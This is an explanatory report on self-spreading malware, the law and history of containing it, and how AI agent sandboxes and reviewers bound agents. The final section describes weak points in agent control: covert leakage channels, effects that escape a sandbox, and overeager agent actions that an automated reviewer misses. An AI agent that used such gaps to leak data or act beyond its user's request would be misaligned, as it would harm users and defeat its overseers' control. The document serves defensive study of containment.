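Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread widely, but Stuxnet was selective in what it damaged, while NotPetya did indiscriminate damage. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was built to disrupt the centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. NotPetya appeared in 2017 and was aimed mainly at Ukraine. Several governments, including those of the United Kingdom and the United States, later blamed Russia for it. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) compares the two programs to see what their designers had tried to limit.

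| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | More than 100,000 computers worldwide | Computers worldwide, with most of the damage outside Ukraine |
| **Damage** | Made equipment at Natanz run at the wrong speeds | Effectively destroyed the computers it infected |
| **Built-in limits** | A payload that ran only on a specific configuration of equipment, and an end date of 24 June 2012 for spreading | No means of telling targets from bystanders |
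| **Bystanders** | The energy company Chevron found it on its systems but suffered no damage | The shipping company Maersk alone reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers |

In *Easier Said Than Done*, an article on legal reviews of cyber weapons, Brown and Metcalf (2014) noted that Stuxnet turned up on many computers outside Iran, apparently without damaging them. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said the program felt as though "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it.

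Stuxnet did bystanders no damage mainly because its payload was accurate. Nothing kept the program off their computers, but the payload checked for the equipment at Natanz and did not run when it found something else. A faulty check could have caused damage at other industrial plants that Stuxnet reached. By approving Stuxnet-like malware, the Tallinn experts therefore allow a state to rely on an accurate payload where it has no firm control over the spread. Their approval supports a separate containability requirement less strongly than the wording of the effects limb suggests.

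The end date would have worked however badly the payload chose its targets, and in this respect it resembles the time limits on scattered mines. It was a loose limit, though, because it fell about two years after researchers discovered the program. It also did not remove the copies already on people's computers.

NotPetya had neither kind of protection. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but its encryption was irreversible, so paying could not recover the data. Under the French threshold, such damage would easily count as an attack if the operation were part of an armed conflict. A test that required physical damage might exclude it, even though Maersk lost tens of thousands of machines. That test becomes harder to defend as a society depends more on computers.

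### Judging a program by its design

IHL judges a weapon's nature separately from its use, but Kaminska and colleagues argue that this distinction does not hold for automated malware. A soldier with a rifle chooses each target, whereas the designers of malware decide in advance where it will run and what it will damage. Because nobody makes those choices again after its release, the design determines how the malware is used.

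Under a proposed norm that would not be legally binding, states would design cyber operations so that they do not inflict damage indiscriminately. Stuxnet met this standard, but NotPetya did not. States would review each operation before launching it, and outside analysts who found a copy of the program could take it apart to check whether its payload was selective.

Such outside checking would be valuable because states do not have to publish their own weapons reviews. A self-spreading program gives the people it affects much of the relevant evidence, and lets other states support an accusation with more than the number of victims.

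The proposed norm is stricter about mistakes than the Tallinn rule. Kaminska and colleagues say that it would apply whether a program was indiscriminate on purpose or because of a coding error or an unforeseen interaction between systems. Negligence would break the norm. Under the Tallinn rule, a state has a defence if the malfunction was unforeseeable. The stricter approach suits a program that nobody can recall, since its victims suffer the same loss whether or not its designers meant well.

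Stuxnet complicates the claim that the design of self-spreading code settles whether its use is lawful. Its operators released more than one version, and *Limiting Viral Spread* attributes the spread beyond Natanz, which was very probably unintended, to a change in how they released it. The design was enough to predict what Stuxnet would damage, but not to predict reliably how far it would spread, because that depended partly on a choice its operators made later.

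Judging a program afterwards also comes too late for the people it has harmed, and is possible only if somebody finds a copy. It can help assign blame and perhaps deter future designers, but it cannot replace a limit that works during the operation.

### Operations outside the law of war

Even a clear rule in international humanitarian law (IHL) about self-spreading code would not apply to most of the code that states release. Just Security's *Germany's Positions on International Law in Cyberspace Part II* reports that the European Union, NATO and every state that had published a view accept that IHL governs cyber operations during armed conflict. But most operations take place outside an armed conflict, or do too little physical harm to count as attacks within one.

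International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to a cyber operation only if the operation is part of an armed conflict. Germany's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) says that a party to the conflict must carry out the operation against its opponent and that the operation must contribute to its military effort. This can be hard to establish when nobody admits responsibility. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) says it was unclear whether IHL applied to the operations that affected Ukraine from 2015 to 2017, because their authorship was contested. The three, ICRC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, have no doubt that IHL governs cyber operations that are part of a conflict.

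Kaminska and colleagues see the level of harm as the greater obstacle. They accept that NotPetya began in the context of the Russia-Ukraine conflict, but place it below the threshold of a use of force because it caused economic and data losses and no physical injury. The British government condemned its "indiscriminate design", and the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate". Both used the vocabulary of IHL, yet Kaminska and colleagues found no state that had formally declared NotPetya a violation of international law.

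Their proposed norm is meant to fill this gap, but states have been slow to agree even on a description of the problem. Early drafts of the final report from a UN working group on information security listed automation and autonomy in cyber operations as a concern. The Netherlands supported the passage, arguing that operations that act and develop independently are outside their initiators' control once launched, so nobody can ensure that they comply with international law. The passage did not win consensus, and when the group finished in March 2021, the concern appeared only in a separate summary by the chair.

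### Whether spread alone counts as an effect

In its 2021 position paper, Germany accepts more plainly than any other government that malware can spread widely into civilian systems without violating the principle of distinction, as long as it damages only a specific military target. Germany considers computer viruses unlawful if they are designed to spread harmful effects uncontrollably, because they cannot properly distinguish military from civilian systems. It does not count merely intruding into a foreign network and copying data as an attack.

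Germany's broad definition of an attack narrows this permission. The definition includes harmful effects on electronic systems or the information they hold, even without physical damage. Malware that corrupted bystanders' files would therefore be hard to defend as harmless, even if every computer kept running. Germany also suggests that attackers consider a deactivation mechanism as one of the precautions they owe to civilians.

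The United States takes a similar view of spread but gives less weight to minor harm. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations* (2015) describes a destructive virus "programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably" in civilian internet systems as an inherently indiscriminate weapon, although the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. The department also says that commanders who weigh civilian harm need not count inconvenience, temporary losses or a business's inability to trade online. It treats effects that are only temporary or reversible as a sign that an operation is not an attack, and so falls outside the rules on attacks, but it adds that operations should still not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

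The opposing argument is that a program affects people as soon as it is on their computers, because they have lost control over what runs there even if the payload never runs. Few lawyers would call this violence, but it may be unlawful under other rules. France says that an organ of another state breaches French sovereignty if it produces any effects on French territory by digital means. Germany does not count negligible effects as a breach. A state could therefore comply with IHL when it releases a harmless worm and still violate the rights of the countries the worm reaches.

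Cleaning up is a more tangible burden. A company that finds unknown malware on its network cannot assume that the payload will stay inactive, so it has to investigate, and may shut systems down while it does. Even a small burden on each victim can add up. If checking and cleaning each computer took, say, two hours, 100,000 computers would need 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. According to Kaminska and colleagues, Stuxnet's operators could probably have deleted the program from computers that were not its target, but chose not to.

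Existing legal tests deal poorly with working time lost in responding to an infection. Under the French threshold for an attack, a system must stop providing its service until somebody restores it, so an infected computer that works normally does not qualify. If its owner disconnects it as a precaution, the service stops, but the attacker can say that the owner chose to disconnect it. That reaction is predictable, though, and the Tallinn Manual requires planners to count indirect damage that they should expect. Whether lost working time is damage or only inconvenience remains open.

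Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it explodes, self-spreading malware also leaves copies with everyone it reaches, and some of them may learn from the code or adapt it. A 2011 Pentagon report, which the US Department of Defense quotes in its manual, observed that even software "might be minimally repurposed for malicious action". The remark was about why cyber weapons are hard to define, but it applies more strongly to code already built to do damage. A kill switch or end date in the original code cannot stop someone who has removed it from their copy.

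The first state is harder to hold legally responsible for such reuse, because another person's decision comes between the release and the harm. The US Department of Defense says that planners need not weigh remote harms, and harm from later reuse could well be remote. However, the argument correctly describes what has escaped the first state's control.

France comes closest to making control a requirement in itself. It says that IHL prohibits malware that deliberately reproduces and spreads "with no possible control or reversibility" and is therefore likely to cause significant damage to critical civilian systems. This could mean that uncontrolled spread is enough to make malware unlawful, because damage is its likely result, or that someone must still show that damage is likely in the particular case. The second reading fits better with the rest of the French position, in which France recommends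 two features that Stuxnet had in some form: a deactivation time and a payload that activates only on a network the attacker has already identified.

Under current IHL, the German view has the stronger support, provided that bystanders' systems and data are not harmed. But part of the reason for tolerating harmless spread is that a commander's alternative may be more destructive. The US Department of Defense notes that a cyber operation may be preferable to conventional weapons because it can achieve a military goal reversibly and without physical destruction. Slowing 100,000 computers is minor compared with an air strike. A company rarely deploys an AI agent in place of conventional weapons, so it cannot use that justification for effects it is unable to contain.

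## What happened when harmless or helpful programs were allowed to spread?

Self-copying programs have caused serious disruption even when their writers meant no harm. One experiment crashed about 100 computers in a research laboratory, a student's program disrupted much of the early internet, and a program that repaired infected computers cut many US Navy staff off from email. Faults in the code caused part of this harm. The rest came from many copies running at once, or from changes made to computers without their owners' consent, and a program without faults could have caused harm in these ways too.

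### Xerox's worm programs

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) took the name "worm" from a science-fiction novel in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" that runs loose on a network. The Xerox Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many sat idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote their worms to use the idle machines together as one large computer. Each worm consisted of segments running on different machines, and if one segment failed, the others started a replacement elsewhere. One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

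Colleagues had to trust these programs with their computers, so there were limits on what a worm could do. It could start only on an idle machine that accepted its request, and a user could take the machine back at any time by restarting it. The programs also could not write to a machine's own disk, which protected files on any disk left in the drive. Shoch and Hupp found no case in which a worm had attempted to write to one.

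One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted the normal idle program on one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. Some of the machines were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved across the network.

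The worm had a built-in emergency stop, a message that made every segment quit whatever it was doing. It ended all worm activity but left 100 crashed Altos around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to walk to each one.

The corrupted copy was a fault, and a check on each new copy might have caught it. Other problems arose even when every segment followed its instructions. If someone briefly disconnected the middle of a network cable, each segment of a two-segment worm would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving four segments instead of two once the cable was reconnected. Another problem came at the end of a large test, when up to 120 machines had to fetch their normal software from the same server, which could not supply them all at once. Shoch and Hupp made each machine wait for a roughly random interval first.

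They also wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. After the early tests, the worms ran without problems until somebody deliberately stopped them, and one ran for over a month. The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev wrote in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that crashes forced the pair to end the experiments, but their own account contradicts this.

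The Xerox worms are good evidence that people can contain self-copying code, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One organisation owned all the machines, the users had agreed to take part, and someone could walk to every computer if necessary.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet on 2 November 1988. The US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed the program to use little computing time, so that it would not interfere with anyone's work, and gave it no destructive payload.

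Morris also tried to limit how many copies built up on each computer by having a copy end when somebody shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two. But he badly underestimated how often the program would return to computers that already had it. Copies built up much faster than shutdowns could clear them, and many machines became too slow to use. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of worm containment by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that the worm infected several thousand computers and disrupted communication across the internet. The infected computers may have been a tenth of all those then online.

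Morris had no way to recall the program. When he realised what was happening, he arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The worm had clogged the network that carried the message, and the court found that the message arrived too late to help. Over the following days, programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

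The runaway copying was a mistake, and a better estimate would have made the worm much less disruptive. But it would still have been running on thousands of computers without permission, and anyone who noticed it would have had to find out what it was. Bontchev, writing in the 1990s, thought that the time and money people spent removing unwanted programs far outweighed the value of the data that destructive viruses had deleted. He gave no figures, and later programs such as NotPetya destroyed far more, but his point applies even to an uninvited program that works exactly as its author intended.

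### Welchia

In the early 1970s a demonstration program, Creeper, moved between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. Shoch and Hupp mention that a later program, Reaper, followed it and logged out any copies it found. In August 2003 an unknown author used the same idea against Blaster, a worm then infecting Windows computers around the world. The new program, Welchia, removed Blaster and installed the Microsoft update that protected against it. The trade blog Smarter MSP reports that Welchia was set to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

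Welchia reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, the US Navy's network for its shore-based staff, on the afternoon of 18 August. It slowed web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Many people lost email and internet access but could still use the programs on their own computers, and officials told Nextgov (*Virus worms into NMCI*, 2003) that the network had not fully crashed. Smarter MSP describes a complete shutdown of the unclassified system, but the Navy told IT World Canada at the time that earlier statements about the network going offline were inaccurate.

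Other organisations had trouble too. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) lists the Department of Veterans Affairs among the government agencies affected. Smarter MSP reports that Welchia disrupted visa processing at the State Department and that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand.

The Navy said it had contained the Welchia worm by the next day. Its contractor began installing an antivirus update within minutes of the update's release, but according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), the worm had already affected many users' systems. Staff then had to clean the infected machines.

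Most of the disruption came from the traffic Welchia generated as it searched for more computers to repair. A Navy official called the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning the traffic overloaded the network and kept people from using it. This was partly a design fault, because a program that searched more slowly would have produced less traffic. But Blaster was spreading at the same time, and a slower Welchia would have left more computers unprotected for longer.

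Even if Welchia had generated no noticeable traffic, it would still have installed Microsoft's update on Navy computers before the Navy had finished checking whether the update was safe for them. The Navy already had the update, which was about a month old, and was testing it before a rollout planned for that same week. Route Fifty concluded that organisations should install updates as soon as possible. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't mean a stranger should have made the choice for the Navy.

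In *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy network had been unusable. He thought this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. His judgment leaves out the computers that Welchia protected from Blaster, which a fair assessment would have to include. But Welchia's benefits and harms fell on different people. According to Smarter MSP, Blaster had not infected the Navy at all when Welchia caused the outage.

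### The argument over beneficial viruses

Fred Cohen, whose research in the 1980s helped establish the study of computer viruses, believed that self-copying programs could be useful. A virus copies itself into other programs while a worm is self-contained, but Cohen's mathematical definition of a virus covers both. *Computer Virus*, a profile of Cohen (Zandi, 2014), describes his idea of "maintenance viruses" that would delete old files, free disk space and check for errors, tasks that system administrators would otherwise do by hand. In a 1991 paper, Cohen complained that researchers had not properly considered such uses and wrote, "I don't think we can afford to ignore the implications."

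Cohen also had a more ambitious idea, similar to the one behind the Xerox worms. Most computers are idle most of the time. According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, he wanted programs to find this spare capacity and copy themselves across it, so that huge numbers of copies could work on very large problems. The programs would survive as individual computers came and went.

Cohen proposed to keep these programs under control. In the design that Bontchev describes, a maintenance virus would enter a computer only if the owner had created a particular file there as an invitation. Each copy would record how much work it had done, and copies that did too little would shut down automatically. An administrator could get rid of the program by removing the invitation file from every machine.

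Bontchev, who worked at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, asked members of an online forum why they thought beneficial viruses were a bad idea and sorted their answers into twelve objections. He concluded that a self-copying program could overcome all twelve, although most people would no longer think of it as a virus. Many of his solutions use digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a program or message and whether anyone has altered it. The table shows what his kind of design can and cannot address in six of the objections.

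| Objection | What better design can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Control:** the author cannot choose which computers the program reaches | Admit the program only where an owner has sent a signed invitation | Keep control of a program that also spreads uninvited |
| **Resources:** copies use up memory, disk space and network capacity | Allow one small copy on each computer | Make the cost zero, or make an owner willing to bear it |
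| **Bugs:** the author cannot withdraw every faulty copy | Send signed updates and stop commands | Reach a computer that is switched off, or undo what a copy has already done |
| **Consent:** the program changes other people's data without permission | Wait until the owner asks for it | Replace the owner's decision with the author's good intentions |
| **Misuse:** someone could add harmful code to a helpful program | Let computers reject copies without a valid signature | Protect computers that don't check |
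| **Effectiveness:** an ordinary program could do the same job | Reserve self-copying for the few tasks that need it | Justify the extra risk where an ordinary program would do |

Even a program that asks for consent before installing itself can cause harm. Bontchev imagines this happening on a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. If the question appears just as the computer needs to act, and nobody is there to answer, the delay could kill a patient. He therefore wanted programs to stay off a computer unless its owner had requested them in advance.

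Cohen's maintenance virus came close to meeting these standards, and Bontchev accepted that it dealt with several of the objections. But the invitation was only a file with a certain name, and nothing stopped an attacker from altering the program. The virus also saved no work, because each computer could already delete its own temporary files on a schedule. Bontchev made a similar complaint about a virus that encrypted people's disks to protect their privacy. It was practical only with its ability to spread turned off, which left an ordinary encryption program.

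His best example of useful self-copying was an antivirus program on a company network. Whenever an employee logged in, the program checked which version the computer had and offered to install a newer one. Anyone who refused could not use the network. *The Good Virus* (2011), a post on the security company blog WeLiveSecurity, described this as "pretty much how we do it now".

The company's program avoids most of Welchia's problems because the company owns the network and decides which computers may join it. If the program has a bug, the company can send a correction by the same route. But unlike Welchia, the program cannot reach computers whose owners have not asked for it, which makes it more like an ordinary update. Better code can therefore solve much of the resource problem without limiting a program's spread, but solving the problems of control and consent requires such limits.

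In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects to helpful worms mainly because they act without consent. He understands their appeal, since getting people to update their computers takes a lot of pleading and manual work. But he thinks a worm is a terrible idea precisely because it removes the need to persuade anyone.

One reply is that the owner is not the only person with something at stake, because an unprotected computer can infect others, much as an unvaccinated person can. This is a reasonable argument for letting somebody overrule an owner in some cases, but it does not show that the worm's anonymous author should be the one to do it. Courts have since allowed police to remove malware from people's computers without asking the owners first.

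### How quickly copies multiply

A worm's early growth is a matter of doubling. While most vulnerable computers are still uninfected, each copy produces new copies at a roughly steady rate, so twice as many copies produce twice as many new ones. If *d* is the time the worm takes to double, the number of infections after time *t* is:

infections = starting number × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The Slammer worm appeared in January 2003, and its infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Infections by Code Red, a worm from July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. At these rates, the sixteen doublings that turn one infection into 65,536 would take Slammer a little over two minutes and Code Red almost ten hours.

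No worm can keep doubling for ever, because it runs out of computers to infect. Epidemiologists describe this slowdown with an equation that Moore, Shannon and colleagues borrowed for worms:

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Here *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable computers and β is the rate at which each copy makes contact with them. At first *i* is tiny, so (1 − *i*) is close to one and the infected share doubles every 0.69/β. When half the computers have the worm, half of its contacts reach computers that already have it. In this model, a worm takes about 6.6 early doubling times to go from 1 per cent of vulnerable computers to 50 per cent. That would be about four hours for Code Red and 56 seconds for Slammer, which is too short for an engineer to respond.

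The Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), a preliminary analysis, reports at least 75,000 victims and probably considerably more. The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the internet had no capacity left for its traffic. Slammer had no malicious payload, yet it disabled database servers and cut many sites off from the internet. All of the damage came from the number of copies and the speed at which they worked, so inspecting the payload would not have predicted it.

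### Reaction time and coverage

How quickly a worm must be stopped depends on how fast it grows. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers. They defined reaction time as the period from the first infection until defences across the network were blocking the worm. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent after 24 hours.

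Moore and colleagues required a defence to work in 95 out of 100 simulated outbreaks, because one designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. A worm that finds a few victims early by luck can spread much faster than usual. With no defence, the average simulated outbreak reached 55 per cent of the computers after four hours, but the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks reached 80 per cent or more.

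The simulations began with an ideal case in which every network took part and received warnings instantly. One defence blocked all traffic from computers known to have the worm. It had to react within 20 minutes because it needed to identify each newly infected computer separately. Another defence recognised the worm's code and blocked it from any source. It could take up to two hours to react because a single warning covered every copy. But against a worm that searched for new victims 100 times as fast as Code Red, even this second defence had to react within about two minutes.

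Incomplete coverage was a more stubborn problem. Moore and colleagues kept the two-hour reaction time but put the better defence in only some parts of the internet:

| Where the defence operated | Share of vulnerable computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | Less than 1 per cent |
| Customer networks in three-quarters of the internet's separately run systems | More than 25 per cent |
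| The 40 best-connected of those systems | Less than 5 per cent |

The 40 well-connected systems did better because so much of the internet's traffic passes through them. But with a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, the 100 best-connected systems could not keep infections below 18 per cent, even if they reacted in less than a second. These systems covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable computers, but the worm still spread through the rest.

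People reacted much more slowly than any of these defences. During the real Code Red outbreak, most of the affected computers took sixteen days to get the update that fixed the flaw, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly the whole internet.

Their exact figures apply to the internet of 2001 and to worms that choose targets at random, so they cannot predict how an outbreak would go today. The distinction between speed and coverage applies more generally. Even if an operator can stop an AI agent within a second, any jobs the agent has already started on systems that the stop command doesn't reach will continue.

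### Stopping a worm and undoing its effects

WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code. Registering the address worked as an off switch that stopped most new copies from doing any damage, though Hutchins did not know beforehand that it would.

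The switch did not help people whose files WannaCry had already locked. NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments because of the attack, but it did not know how many family doctor appointments were lost. The switch also did not stop the worm permanently, and more than a year later a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

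An end date stops a program without anyone having to send a command, but it depends on each computer's clock being right. Code Red stopped spreading late in the month, but computers with wrong clocks then helped restart it. Welchia's end date was more than four months after its release, much too late to help the Navy.

Police have removed malware more deliberately, although this has taken months. In January 2021, police and judicial authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. The police used the servers to send the infected computers a replacement file, which cut them off from the criminals and then removed Emotet in April.

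The file did not remove other malware Emotet had already installed, and the police could not take back the email passwords it had stolen. The police gave more than four million affected email addresses to a public service where people could check whether theirs was among them. Emotet returned in November 2021, after its operators built new servers.

The removal of PlugX, which the US Department of Justice announced in January 2025, is closer to what Welchia's author was trying to do. PlugX is spying software, and one version could copy itself. Judges approved a series of warrants that let the FBI delete it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI worked with French police and the French security company Sekoia, and told the owners about the deletion afterwards through their internet providers.

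The FBI's PlugX operation, like Welchia, altered people's computers without asking them. But the FBI tested the deletion command beforehand, sent it only to computers that already had PlugX, and used nothing that could spread. A court had also approved the operation. It therefore had limits on its reach and duration that Welchia lacked, and someone identifiable was responsible if it went wrong.

These limits also meant that the operation left many copies in place. Sekoia had earlier received signals from infected computers at about 2.5 million internet addresses in six months. One computer may use several addresses, so the number of computers was probably lower, but it was still far more than the FBI cleaned in the United States. Sekoia also warned that a remote command could not reach offline computers or copies on USB drives that were not plugged in. Deleting PlugX also could not recover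 any documents its operators had already taken.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, was easier to remove because it spread through npm, a central public registry from which programmers download ready-made code. It affected more than 500 packages. GitHub, which runs npm, could delete the infected packages and block new ones, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

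Shai-Hulud also collected passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and published them online. The US cyber security agency CISA told organisations to replace any that the worm might have exposed. In November 2025 a second version put stolen information into more than 25,000 public code repositories. Replacing a stolen password prevents further use of it but does not retrieve data that someone copied while it still worked.

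## What do agent sandboxes bound, and what passes through them?

A sandbox can limit which files, computers and accounts an AI agent reaches while it runs, but it can't take back anything the agent was allowed to send out. Many agents are useful because some of their actions have effects outside the sandbox, so this limitation applies equally to agents that work perfectly and agents that fail. Computer scientists have known about a version of this problem since the 1970s.

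### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program passed the data only to the customer.

Suppose a program calculates a company's tax and can open only the files the company gives it. It can still harm the company by getting the tax wrong or by sending the accounts to its author. Lampson observed that if the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong answers as evidence to claim compensation. A leak generally leaves no sign. Checking the program's accuracy would not reveal it, because the tax may still be correct.

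Lampson described confinement as a constraint that someone can impose on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program itself. The simplest constraint is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system. A looser rule lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts the other program or confines it too.

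Some information can still leak through channels the program has a legitimate reason to use. Lampson's example was the customer's bill, which the program's owner has to see and whose details could carry information about the customer. Restricting the form of the bill might reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Information can also leak through covert channels, which nobody designed for communication, such as a program's effect on the speed of the computer it shares. Blocking these completely may be impractical, and Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much information they could carry.

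A tight limit on how much information can leak does not always keep the harm small. Ten bits can distinguish only 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, which is far too few to copy a customer list, but a single bit can reveal whether a company has decided to accept a takeover offer.

### What a sandbox limits

Modern sandboxes for agents mostly limit four things: files, network connections, credentials and running time. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) gives a compact specification for three of them. If *P* is a program that the agent runs, together with every further program that *P* starts, then:

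writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*

reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*

network(*P*) = ∅

time(*P*) ≤ *T*

The first line confines all changes to a working folder, *W*. The second lets the program read that folder and a list of other places, *R*, that it cannot alter. The third blocks all network connections. The fourth ends the session, including anything still running in the background, after a fixed time *T*. Some sandboxes also give each task its own copy of the files, so that one task cannot spoil another.

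Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let an agent use an account. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design in which the agent holds only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved address. The agent can therefore use the account without learning the key, so it cannot pass the key on.

Limits on file access and network access work best together. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and that one with unrestricted file access could get around the network limits.

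The limits hold whatever the agent intends, because the operating system enforces them without the agent's cooperation. It refuses a request to delete a protected folder whether the agent misread its instructions, was deceived by a web page or is malicious. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares such limits with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

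Moon and Varshney also turned the idea into a mathematical proof for PocketFlow, a small piece of software for building agents. They assumed nothing about the AI except that it chooses actions from a fixed list. They proved that whatever sequence of actions it chose, the surrounding software would let through only effects that a written policy permitted. The proof does not depend on the AI's training or ability, so it also holds for more capable models.

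The proof supports containability only if every outside effect passes through the software that Moon and Varshney checked. It does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware underneath. The policy also has to be the right one. If it permits payments, the proof guarantees only that each payment is of a permitted kind. Ordinary sandboxes usually have no such proof and can have faults. After a series of security incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommended that containment never depend on a single barrier.

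### Anthropic's three arrangements

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the computer that hosts them. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls access to memory, files and the network. A container gives a program its own files but shares the host's kernel, so one fault in that kernel affects every container on the machine. gVisor reduces this exposure by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs its own kernel, as a separate computer would.

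In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic described a different arrangement for each of three products:

| Arrangement | Blast radius | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary container** (claude.ai, when it runs code) | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, which lasts for one session | The agent cannot reach the user's own files and keeps no lasting workspace |
| **Sandbox with human approval** (Claude Code, for programmers) | The folder the user is working in | Network access is off by default, and the user must understand the commands the agent wants to run |
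| **Virtual machine** (Claude Cowork, for office work) | The folders the user chooses to share | A whole virtual machine has to start, and a company's security software cannot see inside it |

The temporary container limits damage the most, but its agent is the least useful. The other two products work on files that people care about, so an agent in either one could ruin a year's work without crossing any boundary. Cowork's users can reduce this risk by sharing a folder as read-only, or by letting the agent change files but not delete them.

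Anthropic chose between the arrangements partly based on who would supervise the agent. A programmer can often judge whether a command is dangerous, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary that does not rely on the user's judgement. The table describes that boundary before a user adds connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. Adding connectors expands the blast radius to include whatever the agent can do through those services.

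Strict isolation also made Cowork less reliable. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that handles user interaction outside the machine and kept code execution inside, a change it says had minimal impact on security.

### What human approval can bound

Claude Code originally had no sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

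Later figures support that explanation more directly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. A user who turns them off approves every action without reading it.

Adding a sandbox cut the number of permission requests by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed within the boundary. The figure measures interruptions, not damage. More actions ran without anyone looking at them, but they were confined to a smaller area. People may also have read the remaining requests more carefully, although the figure does not measure this.

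Approval only determines whether an agent's action happens, so even a perfectly attentive user needs a sandbox to limit how far the action can reach. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's own account can, unless the user also turns on the sandbox.

Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of a person, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. According to Anthropic's May account, auto mode caught about 83 per cent of overeager actions, those that went beyond the user's request, and wrongly blocked about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. It may well be a better reviewer than a tired human. But the other 17 per cent or so still ran with all the access the agent had, which is why Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not in place of one.

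### What isolation costs

Isolation slows agents only a little, mainly because they spend most of their time waiting for the AI model to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files 20 to 40 per cent slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports an overhead of less than 30 per cent on most tested queries for IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party apps separate.

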